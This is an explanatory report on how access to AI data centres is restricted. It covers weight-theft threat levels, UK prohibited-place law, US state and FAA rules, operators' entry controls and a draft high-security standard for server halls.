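# Restricted access to AI data centres: exclusion zones, invitation-only entry and the governance of frontier compute

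## What it means to restrict access to an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled mainly with the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Restricting access to one means deciding who may approach it, enter the site, fly over it or stand beside its machines. Access to a factory or warehouse rarely interests anyone but the owner. Access to AI data centres gets more attention because a small number of them hold a large part of the world's frontier compute, the computing capacity large enough to train or run the most capable AI models, and whoever controls access to these sites decides who can guard, inspect or even see that capacity.

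### What is inside, and why there are so few

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the parts of a data centre. The smallest working unit is the server, a computer without a screen or keyboard that holds chips, memory and storage. Several servers share a rack, a cabinet that supplies power and connects them to each other and to the internet. Nearly everything else on the campus exists to keep the racks running. Electricity comes from the grid or from a plant on site, often through a substation. If the power fails, batteries take over for the first few minutes and diesel generators after that. A cooling system removes heat from the server hall, and fibre-optic cables carry data in and out. In an AI data centre, the racks hold mostly graphics processors or similar chips, with connections fast enough for thousands of them to work on one model.

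Those fast connections are one reason to put so many chips in one place, and cost is another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the largest sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements (*Methodology*). Its cost model gives about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion for servers and networks and the rest for land, buildings and utilities. Few companies can pay that. AI developers therefore often rent their computing from a few very large providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The sites also need a lot of electricity, so many new ones are near major power lines and fibre networks in the American Midwest and South.

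In late November 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, at an estimated 1,246 megawatts. That figure is IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware without its cooling. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, and a typical new data centre in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 megawatts. The estimate was made from outside the site, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking changes quickly. At the start of November an Amazon campus in New Carlisle held first place, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

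The 99 data centres that Epoch tracks hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an operator or a hardware owner. A lawmaker who wanted to restrict access to a site spread out in this way would first have to decide whether it needed one boundary or several.

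### What there is to steal, and from whom

The most valuable things on the site are the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. They take up very little room, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains that a thief would target the weights rather than the training data or the design because someone who has the weights pays only to run the model, not to train it. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that the thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

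None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights. RAND notes that guarding one particular copy then has no value.

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, each based on the kind of attacker a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers, and more experienced people who attack at random |
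| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for an easy target and spend moderate effort on it |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, and insiders (people with legitimate access who misuse it) |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which the top nations can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The world's most capable cyber institutions, when the target is one of their top priorities |

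The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for rules about entry. Keeping strangers out comes fairly early on this scale, since a site at SL2 already has guards, admits only authorised people and logs its visitors. But RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. She said this was her own estimate, since no company publishes its level, and it is now well over a year old.

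The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a site could score well on it and still be easy to sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since set out a separate five-level scale for research ideas, because ideas can leak in other ways, such as through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### From the road to the rack

A fair amount of an AI data centre is visible from above or from public roads, where anyone may stand, because the cooling units, rows of generators and substation are usually outdoors. Epoch's analysts recognise AI data centres by that combination and estimate a site's power partly by counting the fans on its cooling units. They often cannot find out from outside who uses the machines or how much of the site each user has.

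The first boundary is the perimeter fence. It needs to enclose the yard as well as the building, because the yard holds power and cooling equipment that the building cannot run without. An intruder in the yard could not copy a model from there, but could stop the computing by damaging this equipment. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as rival countries draw level in AI. If AI systems come to do most AI research, she argues, even a short interruption might make the leader lose its lead for good. This is conjecture about a situation nobody has yet seen.

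The next barrier is the building's walls and doors, which enclose the control room and the people who run the site. A visitor who gets past them may never see a server but can still overhear a conversation or read a screen.

The boundary around the server hall is the one that matters for protecting model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose how to build it for a site that must withstand the most capable states. Their plan borrows from US rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where officials handle the most secret intelligence. The hall and every other place with a network path to protected information would form a "Red Zone", a windowless enclosure with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. People would enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which would prevent anyone from following a colleague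 in. Shielding would keep radio signals from leaving the room, and separate measures for the power supply would stop anyone from inferring the machines' activity from the power line.

This is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of it is far from current practice. They want laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They start with buildings because a company cannot rebuild a finished hall on short notice.

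The rack is the last boundary, and the draft calls for shielded enclosures around racks that process the most sensitive models. Someone who reaches a rack could steal the chips, which are valuable, since servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of a site's cost. Data is also most exposed here. Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the cables between chips, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt data to compute on it. Thiergart and colleagues observe that the makers of today's commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attack. For now, restricting entry to the hall has to provide protection that the chips do not.

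These boundaries leave two gaps. Cables, pipes and ducts have to pass through every wall, so the draft calls for builders to secure each opening and run the most sensitive data lines through hardened, alarmed conduit. Barriers on the ground also don't prevent observation from the air, so some of the rules for protected sites cover aircraft. Epoch, for example, sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to help tell whether a site is operating.

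### Zones, invitations and the parties behind them

An exclusion zone is an area on, around or above a site that people or aircraft may not enter without permission, under threat of a legal penalty. One surrounds the ruined reactor at Chernobyl, and launch operators clear one before a rocket flight. Invitation-only entry means nobody may enter unless the operator or a government has approved them by name.

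An exclusion zone restricts access to a mapped area, while invitation-only entry limits access to a list of named people. A zone binds even strangers who have never dealt with the company, such as a walker or a drone pilot, and only a state can attach the penalty. An invitation rule binds people who want to come in, and it relies on the owner's right to turn visitors away and on contracts with staff and suppliers. Either can exist without the other. A campus with a wide legal zone around it might issue passes to thousands of construction workers. A building on a busy street might admit only thirty people, which would make it harder to get into than the campus even though the public can walk right up to its wall.

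Four parties can impose these restrictions, and their powers differ.

A site's owner decides who may enter, but has no such authority beyond the property line. The tenant, usually an AI developer or a firm with its own hardware in someone else's building, has the powers its contract gives it. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that about 40% of data centres of all kinds were shared buildings, in which a specialised company supplied power, cooling and security for other firms' machines. Frontier AI sites can also have separate owners and users. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier site, and Anthropic as its user. The company with the most to lose from a theft of model weights may therefore not employ the guards. Outsiders may not know that the owner and user are different companies, because the terms of these deals are often secret.

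A government can control access to a data centre as a lawmaker or as a landlord. As a lawmaker, it can make entry a crime, close the airspace above a site, or require an operator to vet its staff or admit an inspector. When it leases public or military land for a data centre, it can, like any landlord, write conditions of entry into the lease, and the rules that already govern the land may also apply. The effect on the people kept out can be much the same, but the difference is large for anyone who wants to contest the restriction, because a legislature normally debates a statute in public, while a lease is an agreement between two parties.

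Most AI data centres today restrict access through ordinary property law and company rules. Some also fall under national-security, airspace or military-land rules that governments wrote for broader types of site.

### Two things that this is not

"Access to AI" more often means permission to use a model over the internet. A company may refuse certain customers, or a state may require cloud providers to check who their customers are, as Heim and colleagues propose. These limits apply to remote users, and permission to use a model gives a customer no right to enter the server hall. Physical barriers alone can't isolate the machines from the internet, however. RAND observes that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far an operator can isolate the machines that run them.

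The other source of confusion is planning law. Some governments restrict where companies may build data centres, mostly with neighbours, power and water in mind. According to a summary on a news aggregator, AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, New York had not decided whether Governor Hochul's July 2026 executive order on very large data centres covered a 500-megawatt project near Tonawanda Seneca land, which the tribe and the Sierra Club were fighting in court. An access restriction instead limits who may enter a data centre, and it usually comes into play only after the planning dispute is over. Residents may care about both, and a community that has failed to stop construction may want at least to know what goes on inside.

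### Four positions on how closed the sites should be

Some people argue that operators and governments should close frontier sites to outsiders, much as states close their most secret facilities. Others accept strict security but would guarantee entry to inspectors. A third group puts public visibility and the consent of local people first. A fourth warns that closed sites concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls them. A person could hold more than one of these views. The views differ mostly on how much of the danger a physical barrier removes, who decides on entry, and who can overrule that decision.

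## Laws that keep people and drones away from a site

No known law in the United Kingdom or the United States creates an exclusion zone on the ground specifically for AI data centres. Both countries have laws written for military bases, nuclear plants or oil refineries. Some of these may already cover particular data centres, and a minister or a state legislature could extend others to do so.

### What counts as a prohibited place in the UK

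The strictest British rules protect "prohibited places", a category that dates from the Official Secrets Act 1911. The current rules are in the *National Security Act 2023*, and the offences took effect on 20 December 2023.

Section 7 of the Act automatically protects several kinds of place as "prohibited places". They include Crown land used for defence and any building that the intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) own or control and use for their work. They also include any land or building, even if privately owned, where someone develops, makes, operates or stores weapons "or other equipment or capabilities" of British or foreign armed forces.

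Arms factories show how the National Security Act 2023 applies to private companies' sites. The Scottish Community & Activist Legal Project's *Guide to the National Security Act 2023* (2026) reports that "Prohibited place" signs appeared at English arms factories in spring 2024 and at Scottish ones that autumn. In 2025 two activists blocked the entrance to the Leonardo factory in Edinburgh by locking themselves to a van. Police arrested them for breach of the peace, and they were charged under the Act while in custody. After a senior prosecutor intervened, each received a £250 fine without a trial. The guide reports no other known use of the Act against activists in Scotland.

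The same wording could cover some AI data centres. If a company trained or ran a model for the armed forces in a commercial server hall, it would arguably be developing or operating one of their "capabilities" there, and the hall would become a prohibited place without any announcement. The Act treats part of a building as a building, so one tenant's room might qualify without the rest of a shared data centre. A hall in England that ran models for the American military might also qualify. All this is inference from the text, and no court is known to have ruled on it. A commercial data centre with no military or intelligence work inside falls outside section 7.

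### What people may not do near one

The Act creates two main offences and backs them with a police power to give orders.

| | Section 4 | Section 5 | Section 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Accessing, entering, inspecting, passing over or under, approaching or being near the place | The same, except approaching and being near | Disobeying a police order to stop, leave, or move a vehicle or drone |
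| State of mind | The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests | The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they have no authority | The section specifies none for the person; the officer must reasonably believe the order is necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests |
| Maximum prison term | 14 years | 6 months | 3 months |

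Both main offences cover drones and remote access by computer. Section 4 applies to conduct anywhere in the world, and the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. Section 5 applies only in the UK, according to the UK government's factsheet *Prohibited places*.

Under the words "ought reasonably to know", a defendant who failed to draw an obvious conclusion can still be convicted, but the conclusion must follow from other things they did know. A walker who wandered onto an unmarked field would have a better answer to a section 5 charge than one who had passed a sign. The activists' guide omits this part of the test when it says that lack of authority is enough for a conviction. It also gives the maximum sentence as three months, which is the section 6 figure.

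An offence under section 4 requires a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". This could cover protesters as well as spies, even if the protesters sincerely believe that closing a military site would make the country safer. The House of Lords rejected an argument based on a similar belief in *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions* in 1962, when it upheld the convictions of anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to obstruct an airfield. That case concerned the 1911 Act, but the wording was nearly the same. However, the Scottish Community & Activist Legal Project points out that to use section 4 against protesters, prosecutors would probably have to discuss in court what the site does, which the authorities usually prefer to avoid.

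Photography can count as "inspecting" a site under both offences. Section 4 also covers looking at photographs someone else took. An analyst abroad who studied satellite images of a prohibited place for a hostile state could therefore commit the offence without visiting Britain. Section 5 mentions taking photographs, or getting someone else to take them, but doesn't mention looking at them.

It is less clear whether section 5 covers a photograph taken from a public road, because the text can be read either way. A person acts without authority if they have no right to decide whether they may do something and no consent from anyone who has that right. That makes sense for walking through a gate, because the occupier decides who comes in, but a photographer on a public road ordinarily needs nobody's consent. A defendant would probably argue that nobody was "entitled" to forbid the picture, and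 a prosecutor would reply that Parliament deliberately included photography in the offence.

The police powers extend furthest beyond the site. Any constable may order someone to leave an area "adjacent" to a prohibited place, even if it is public land, and these sections don't define how far "adjacent" extends. The officer must reasonably believe that the order is necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests, but doesn't need to suspect a hostile purpose. Section 6 gives people who disobey such an order no defence of reasonable excuse, although the same part of the Act gives one to people who disobey orders at a military aircraft crash site. The UK government explains that the crash site defence protects people with a legitimate reason to be there, such as landowners.

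The government polices the surroundings because an attacker may not need to go inside. In 2018 four Russian agents hired a car and scouted the area around the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which was investigating the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal. Dutch security services stopped them and found equipment in the boot for attacking the building's Wi-Fi. If something similar happened at a British prohibited place, police could order the car away before they had evidence for a more serious charge.

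### How a minister can add a site

Section 8 lets a minister designate further prohibited places by regulation if the minister reasonably considers it necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The minister must take into account what the site is for, what information it holds or processes, and what technology or material is there.

This test suits AI data centres fairly well. A frontier site holds model weights and a large concentration of scarce chips, and a minister could cite either. Under the 1911 Act, a minister could designate a site with no defence purpose only by showing that information about it would be useful to an enemy. The present test requires no enemy or specific threat, but designation must be necessary, so a minister would have to explain why ordinary trespass law and the operator's own guards were insufficient. No published decision shows how that reasoning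 would apply to a data centre.

The *National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023* designate some sites by name, including Sellafield and Dounreay, and others by description. One description covers any licensed site that has a reactor and holds certain nuclear material. A minister who designates by description doesn't need to issue new regulations each time a company opens another site that fits.

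Two entries are especially relevant to data centres. One is Nucleus, an archive at Wick Airport in Scotland that holds records and has no reactor. The other covers any land or building that holds software for enriching uranium, or information "capable of use in connection with" enrichment. Read literally, this wording could include a commercial data centre where a customer stores enrichment designs. A court might read it more narrowly, because the explanatory note describes the designated places as connected to the civil nuclear industry. Under either reading, the government has already used the information in a building as a reason to protect it. Regulations for AI could similarly cover, for example, any building that holds the weights of a model above some level of capability.

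The nuclear regulations also cover some construction sites. Land with development consent for a nuclear power station is protected before the station is licensed if it lies within five kilometres of an existing site with a reactor. Land further away is protected only once it becomes a licensed site. An equivalent rule for AI would need to specify when protection begins, because operators often open a campus one building at a time.

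*The National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* are an example of designating a single site. The Home Office laid them before Parliament on 2 December 2024, according to UK Parliament's record (2024). They went through the "negative procedure", under which regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them. A House of Lords scrutiny committee had no comment, and the parliamentary process ended in January 2025.

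No data centre has been confirmed as designated under section 8, and the civil nuclear regulations list none. A British data centre could still be a prohibited place, because a site may qualify by description, or automatically under section 7, and nobody has to publish its name in either case. Simon Phippard of the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in Conventus Law's *Flight restriction zones, protected spaceports and 'prohibited places'* that he knew of no definitive list of prohibited places, but understood that work to identify and publicise them was under way.

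The lack of a list is a particular problem for drone pilots. The no-drone zone around a protected British airport has published dimensions and usually reaches 2,000 feet above the ground. Prisons have had mapped zones since January 2024. A prohibited place has no stated ceiling, so Phippard warns that a flight over one at any height might be an offence if prosecutors could prove the required state of mind. If the aim were only to keep drones away from a data centre, a mapped restriction under aviation law would give pilots much clearer notice.

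### What critical infrastructure status changed

In September 2024 the UK government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. Its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, presented this mainly as a way to support the industry during a serious incident. Officials quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, said a dedicated government team would watch for threats, give operators priority access to the security agencies, and coordinate the emergency services if something went wrong.

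This status did not make any data centre a prohibited place, create a new trespass offence, or close any road or airspace. The sector also remained outside cyber-security regulation, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that last point. The UK government's *Data centres* explains that the Bill would make data centres "essential services" and require operators to manage risks to them, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. The duties would begin at one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts for a company that runs a data centre only for its own needs. Any frontier AI site would be far above both limits. The Bill's definition of a data centre service includes the site's security systems, so Ofcom might eventually have a role in regulating fences and locks. But the duties would fall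 on operators and would place no new restrictions on outsiders. The Bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Unlike "critical national infrastructure", the label "key national infrastructure" in the Public Order Act 2023 carries a criminal penalty. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly interferes with a listed facility's use or operation can be jailed for up to a year. When Parliament passed the Act, the list covered transport, oil, gas, electricity generation and newspaper printing, but not data centres. Ministers can extend it. They proposed adding the life sciences, including animal-testing laboratories, after protests at such sites, according to Hansard's report of a committee debate (2025). Members from several parties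 objected that existing laws were adequate, and some wanted the full House of Commons to debate the change instead of a committee. The change took effect on 12 February 2026, according to the law firm Bates Wells. A government that wanted to protect data centres from disruptive protest could add them to the list in the same way, which would be less drastic than making them prohibited places.

### Louisiana and the state critical infrastructure laws

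American states have no equivalent of the prohibited place, but many impose heavier penalties for trespass on critical infrastructure. Whether those penalties apply to a data centre depends on how the state defines critical infrastructure. Louisiana is a useful example because Meta is building one of its largest AI data centres there and the legislature expanded its law in 2026.

The main statute is R.S. 14:61, on "unauthorized entry of a critical infrastructure". It mainly covers deliberately going behind the barrier around a listed facility without permission. It also covers entering a marked restricted area, so a contractor with a pass for one part of the site could commit the offence by going into another. The version passed in 2018 set a maximum of five years in prison, far above the usual penalty for trespass.

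The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026), which became Act 804 and took effect on 1 August 2026, made it a crime to deliberately fly a drone "within or over" a marked restricted area, or critical infrastructure enclosed or surrounded by a physical barrier, without express permission. The pilot need not film anything or intend any harm, and the provision sets no height limit. The act also added a clause covering malicious electronic interference with cameras, computers or control systems at a protected facility.

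The Act also added unauthorised entry to the crimes that can amount to terrorism. Entry counts as terrorism only if the offender intends to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence a government's policy or affect its conduct "by intimidation or coercion". Those last words matter because almost every political protest aims to influence policy. A protester who enters a site to draw attention to its water use wants to change policy by persuasion, and entry with that intent is not terrorism under the statute. Prosecutors could still argue that a blockade or an occupation was coercive. A conviction carries five to twenty years of hard labour, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026).

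All of this applies only to "critical infrastructure". Act 804 adds drinking-water systems and oil and gas operations to the definition, but not data centres. The closest wording is in another law of the same year, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1033* (2026), enacted as Act 188, which refers to "wireline, wireless communications, and data network internet facilities".

It is unclear whether a data centre counts as a data network facility. Data centres are full of network equipment, and many exist to deliver internet services. But the statute's examples, such as fibre-optic lines and broadcast television equipment, carry signals from one place to another, while a hall of AI chips mainly computes. American courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples beside it, and they tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On that approach,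 the statute would probably cover the fibre and network rooms but might not cover the main server hall. This is inference, since no court or state agency is known to have answered the question.

Another difficulty is that Act 188 puts that wording in R.S. 51:3052, whose definitions apply only to their own chapter of state law, so a prosecutor couldn't just carry them over into the trespass statute. The stronger argument for most AI sites may rest on their electricity supply, because R.S. 14:61 has long listed power stations and substations. An intruder who climbed into a campus's substation could face the heavier charge even if the server hall next to it had only ordinary protection. Act 188 also adds government facilities and military installations to R.S. 14:61, which might then cover a data centre on public land.

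Lawmakers who want to cover data centres can name them in the law. Wyoming's legislature did so in 2018 in Senate File 74, a bill on crimes against critical infrastructure, but Governor Matt Mead's veto kept it from becoming law. Around the same time, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, published a model Critical Infrastructure Protection Act based on two Oklahoma laws from 2017. Its list of infrastructure mostly covered energy, water, transport and telecommunications. The list included telephone switching offices and fibre-optic lines but did not name data centres, so a state that copied it would face much the same question as Louisiana.

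### The air above American sites

In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls the airspace, which raises doubts about whether state drone bans are valid. In 2017 a federal court struck down parts of a Massachusetts city's drone rules because they conflicted with federal law. But in 2023 the appeals court that covers Louisiana upheld Texas's restrictions on drones over critical infrastructure against a challenge from press photographers. That ruling makes Louisiana's new drone offence more likely to survive, although the two states' laws aren't identical.

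The FAA already restricts drones over many military bases and some Energy Department sites. These restrictions generally follow the facility's boundary and extend up to 400 feet, the usual ceiling for small drones. A federal security agency has to request them, and a private company can't obtain one merely because its building holds valuable chips.

In 2016, Congress tried to fill this gap by telling the FAA to create a process for operators of fixed sites to apply for drone restrictions. Eligible sites included power facilities, refineries, chemical plants, amusement parks and "other locations that warrant such restrictions". The last category could cover data centres, but they are not guaranteed to qualify.

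On 6 May 2026 the FAA proposed a rule to put this into practice by creating standard and special unmanned aircraft flight restrictions (UAFRs). A UAFR would be much closer to an exclusion zone than anything in state trespass law, because it would bind every drone pilot who entered the restricted area.

The FAA's proposal restricts no one until the agency issues a final rule and a site qualifies for and obtains its own unmanned aircraft flight restriction (UAFR). Until then, the proposal creates no federal penalty for ignoring a data centre's "no drones" sign. Even an approved UAFR would apply only to unmanned aircraft, so it wouldn't stop someone from photographing the site from a passenger plane or a satellite. A drone with a good lens might also see a lot from outside the restricted area.

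### Leases on government land

A developer can gain stronger protection by building on land that already has it. Federal law lets the military lease out land it doesn't currently need. In 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for AI data centres on five bases, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, for similar projects.

The lease makes the company a tenant, but the government still owns the land. If the plot is inside the main gate, the company's employees, suppliers and visitors have to pass the base's checks before they reach the data centre's own door. The base commander can bar someone the company would admit. Under federal law, entering a military installation for an unlawful purpose, or returning after an order to stay away, is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. The Energy Department has a separate trespass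 rule for sites where it has posted notices, and entering a fenced area at one of them carries up to a year in prison.

How much of this applies depends on the plot and the lease. A commander can move the security fence so that a leased site lies outside it, which is more convenient for a commercial tenant, but the land may still be part of the installation. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), a protester who had been banned from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California returned to a designated protest area beside a public highway, outside the base's fence but on its land. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the trespass law still applied there. It did not decide whether his prosecution violated the First Amendment.

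President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centres. It requires the Defense Secretary to identify suitable sites on existing military installations and lease land there competitively, subject to security considerations, so a data centre may end up inside a base. Contrary to an online claim, the order does not turn data centres themselves into military installations. One that a company builds on its own land in Ohio or Texas remains private property under ordinary state law, even if the order helped it get a permit.

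### A protester and a camera drone at three sites

A protester might stand with a placard at the fence of an AI data centre while a journalist launches a camera drone nearby, neither intending any damage.

A protester on the pavement outside an ordinary commercial data centre in England commits no offence merely by being there. Stepping over the boundary would usually be a civil matter between the protester and the occupier, but it could become the crime of aggravated trespass if the protester set out to disrupt the work or intimidate the staff. A journalist flying a drone there would have to follow the normal rules on matters such as height and distance from people, but the site would have no drone restriction zone of its own.

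If the same building is a prohibited place, perhaps because one hall runs models for the armed forces, the protester still doesn't breach section 5 by standing nearby. Crossing the boundary knowing that entry is forbidden would be a breach. A constable could order the protester to leave the pavement if the officer reasonably believed this was necessary to protect national safety or interests, and refusing would be a crime. The journalist is at greater legal risk, because flying over the building without permission falls within section 5 if the journalist knew or should have known that it was unauthorised, and the Act has no exception for reporting. Filming from beside the site might also count as "inspecting" it, though it is unresolved who can forbid taking pictures from public land.

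In Louisiana, R.S. 14:61 doesn't apply to the protester on the public side of the fence, because the offence requires entry. If the protester climbs over, they could face the critical infrastructure charge for landing in the substation, but might face only ordinary trespass for landing in the area around the server hall. The terrorism provision would require proof of intent to intimidate or coerce, and a placard is weak evidence of that. The new drone offence applies "within or over" protected infrastructure, so the journalist doesn't commit it by keeping the drone over a neighbouring field. A separate statute, R.S. 14:337, restricts drone filming of certain facilities, such as refineries and chemical plants, and the journalist would need to check whether it also covers any part of the campus.

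On a US military base, the protester and the journalist might break the law before they could see the data centre. If the commander had banned the protester, returning to base land could be a crime, even outside the fence, but standing on a public pavement beyond the base's boundary would not be. The FAA probably restricts flights over the base, and knowingly breaking a restriction imposed for national defence can lead to up to a year in prison. Federal law also restricts photographing military installations that the president has designated as needing protection, with a specific offence for taking pictures from aircraft. Even if the company that owns the servers invited the journalist to film, the flight would still need permission from the base and the FAA.

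## How entry is granted inside the fence

Criminal law can keep strangers away from a data centre, but operators decide under their own rules which employees, repairers and guests may enter. Microsoft, Google and Equinix, which rents out space in shared data centres, have published descriptions of how they do this. By these accounts, entry to large commercial sites is already close to invitation-only, because each person needs individual approval. The descriptions cover each company's data centres in general, so a hall full of frontier AI chips may have stricter, unpublished rules.

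### Layers at a commercial site

At a Microsoft data centre, a steel and concrete fence surrounds the campus, and guards patrol the camera-monitored gates. Inside the building, people must pass a two-factor check that includes biometrics, such as a badge together with a fingerprint. They can then enter only the areas they are approved for, and only for the approved time. Highly sensitive areas require a further check. Anyone going onto the server floor needs prior approval and passes through a full-body metal detector on the way in and out. They may bring only approved devices, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack.

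The site's management team approves each request for access, and a ticketing system tracks it. Access expires unless the person still has a business need for it, and the team reviews the full list of people with access every quarter. If an employee leaves or changes jobs, the system cancels their access immediately.

Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes a similar arrangement in six layers. The first layer is the fence and signs at the property line, and the last is a locked room where staff destroy old disks.

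Most people who work for these companies never see a server. In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Wong (2020) describes her first visit, after years of working at Google with the software developers who depend on its data centres. She explains that Google gives each person only the access their job requires and enforces this with a badge reader at every access point. At some doors, people step one at a time into a tube-shaped chamber that checks their badge and scans their eyes.

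Many on-site employees have no reason to touch a server. Microsoft has one team for the power and cooling equipment and another for repairing servers. It also separates the people who run the buildings from those who manage the software. With this kind of separation, someone who can pull out a disk usually has no password for the system it came from.

Google also plans for attacks by insiders on the server floor. It disables exposed ports, encrypts stored data and, in some cases, locks racks inside alarmed enclosures. If a rack door alarm goes off and a machine's case opens, software can stop the sensitive work, wipe the data and cut the rack off from the network. Google claims even an attacker who reached a machine couldn't extract any data. It gives no test results to support this, and its description of these measures dates from May 2024.

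### Guests and tours

Visitors to a Microsoft site, including tour groups, must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get management's approval before they arrive. Guards check their identity documents and give them a badge marked "Escort Only", which opens no doors. Visitors must stay with their escort while control room staff follow them on camera. They may use their phones only for emergency calls and notes, and Microsoft bans photography.

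In a shared building, the invitation can come from a customer. Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* (IBX is its name for a data centre) explains that each person on a request for a tour or work visit receives their own QR code. On arrival, they must show government ID with a name that matches the visitor list and sign an access form. First-time contacts also give a biometric scan, while one-time visitors get a temporary pass. Everyone must check out when they leave. Equinix deactivates a person's access if they haven't checked in at any of its sites for a year.

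Neither company's visitor instructions contain a separate procedure for journalists or politicians, so they would presumably enter as ordinary guests or negotiate their own terms. A reporter might mind the non-disclosure agreement more than the escort, because the agreement could limit what they publish. Wong shared a video of her tour, but she was a Google employee writing on the company's blog.

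### Ducts, cable pits and meet-me rooms

Most of these measures control doors, but the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises the owners of sensitive sites, also draws attention to other ways through the walls. Its *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, last updated in February 2023, applies to all types of data centre.

NPSA recommends different defences against force and stealth. Thieves and terrorists need time, so it advises owners to deter them, detect them early and delay them until help arrives. Delay matters less against spies, who want to go unnoticed, so NPSA recommends placing barriers, access controls and detection as close as possible to whatever needs protection. This also helps against insiders, who may have a valid pass for every outer layer.

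Data centres have unusually large ventilation and cooling systems, and some ducts are wide enough for a person. NPSA advises owners to fit grilles or cages to these, and mesh to smaller ducts that someone could use to pass an object out of a secure area. It also recommends locks and monitoring for the covers of underground cable chambers. The "meet-me room", where telecommunications networks connect to each other and to customers' racks, is another weak point. It is a part of each customer's boundary that someone else controls.

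The computer system that runs the cooling and ventilation needs similar care, since disrupting it could shut down the site. NPSA asks owners whether they operate it from a secure area rather than, for example, the reception desk. It also wants owners to give customers security information only under a non-disclosure agreement, and to keep sensitive design details off public planning websites, so residents may find less there about what is being built nearby.

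### What the SL5 draft takes from the SCIF

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues puts the strictest controls close to the asset too. It takes rules on sound, alarms, sealed walls, interlocking doors and radio shielding from Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rulebook for SCIFs. Walls must block speech, and sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Under the SCIF rules, guards must respond within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. The five-minute limit seems to fit a server hall better, because a running server can't go into a safe, but the draft doesn't specify which limit applies.

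The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the sealed Red Zone, and lists the cameras and microphones with video-conferencing equipment. Read literally, the ban would remove the rack cameras that commercial operators rely on, but it may be meant to cover only conferencing equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues adapt rules written for government secrets. They replace classified information with "SL5-protected information", which includes the most capable models; a government clearance with a private vetting level; and the government official who would accredit a SCIF with the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Under the last change, a company would certify itself, and they list as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance.

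The largest additions for AI are network restrictions. The whole SL5 network would have no connection to outside networks. Within it, any system that works directly with the protected weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave" in a single facility, with a hardware limit on how much data can leave per second.

This limit works because weights are large, and the time needed to copy them out is their size divided by the permitted rate. If a model took up one terabyte, a thief with full control of the connection would need about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. These figures are illustrative, since the draft leaves the limit to be worked out for each model and threat. A tight limit also restricts legitimate work. Ten kilobytes per second allows only about 2,500 tokens of plain English text each second, so the draft suggests removing a model's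 intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

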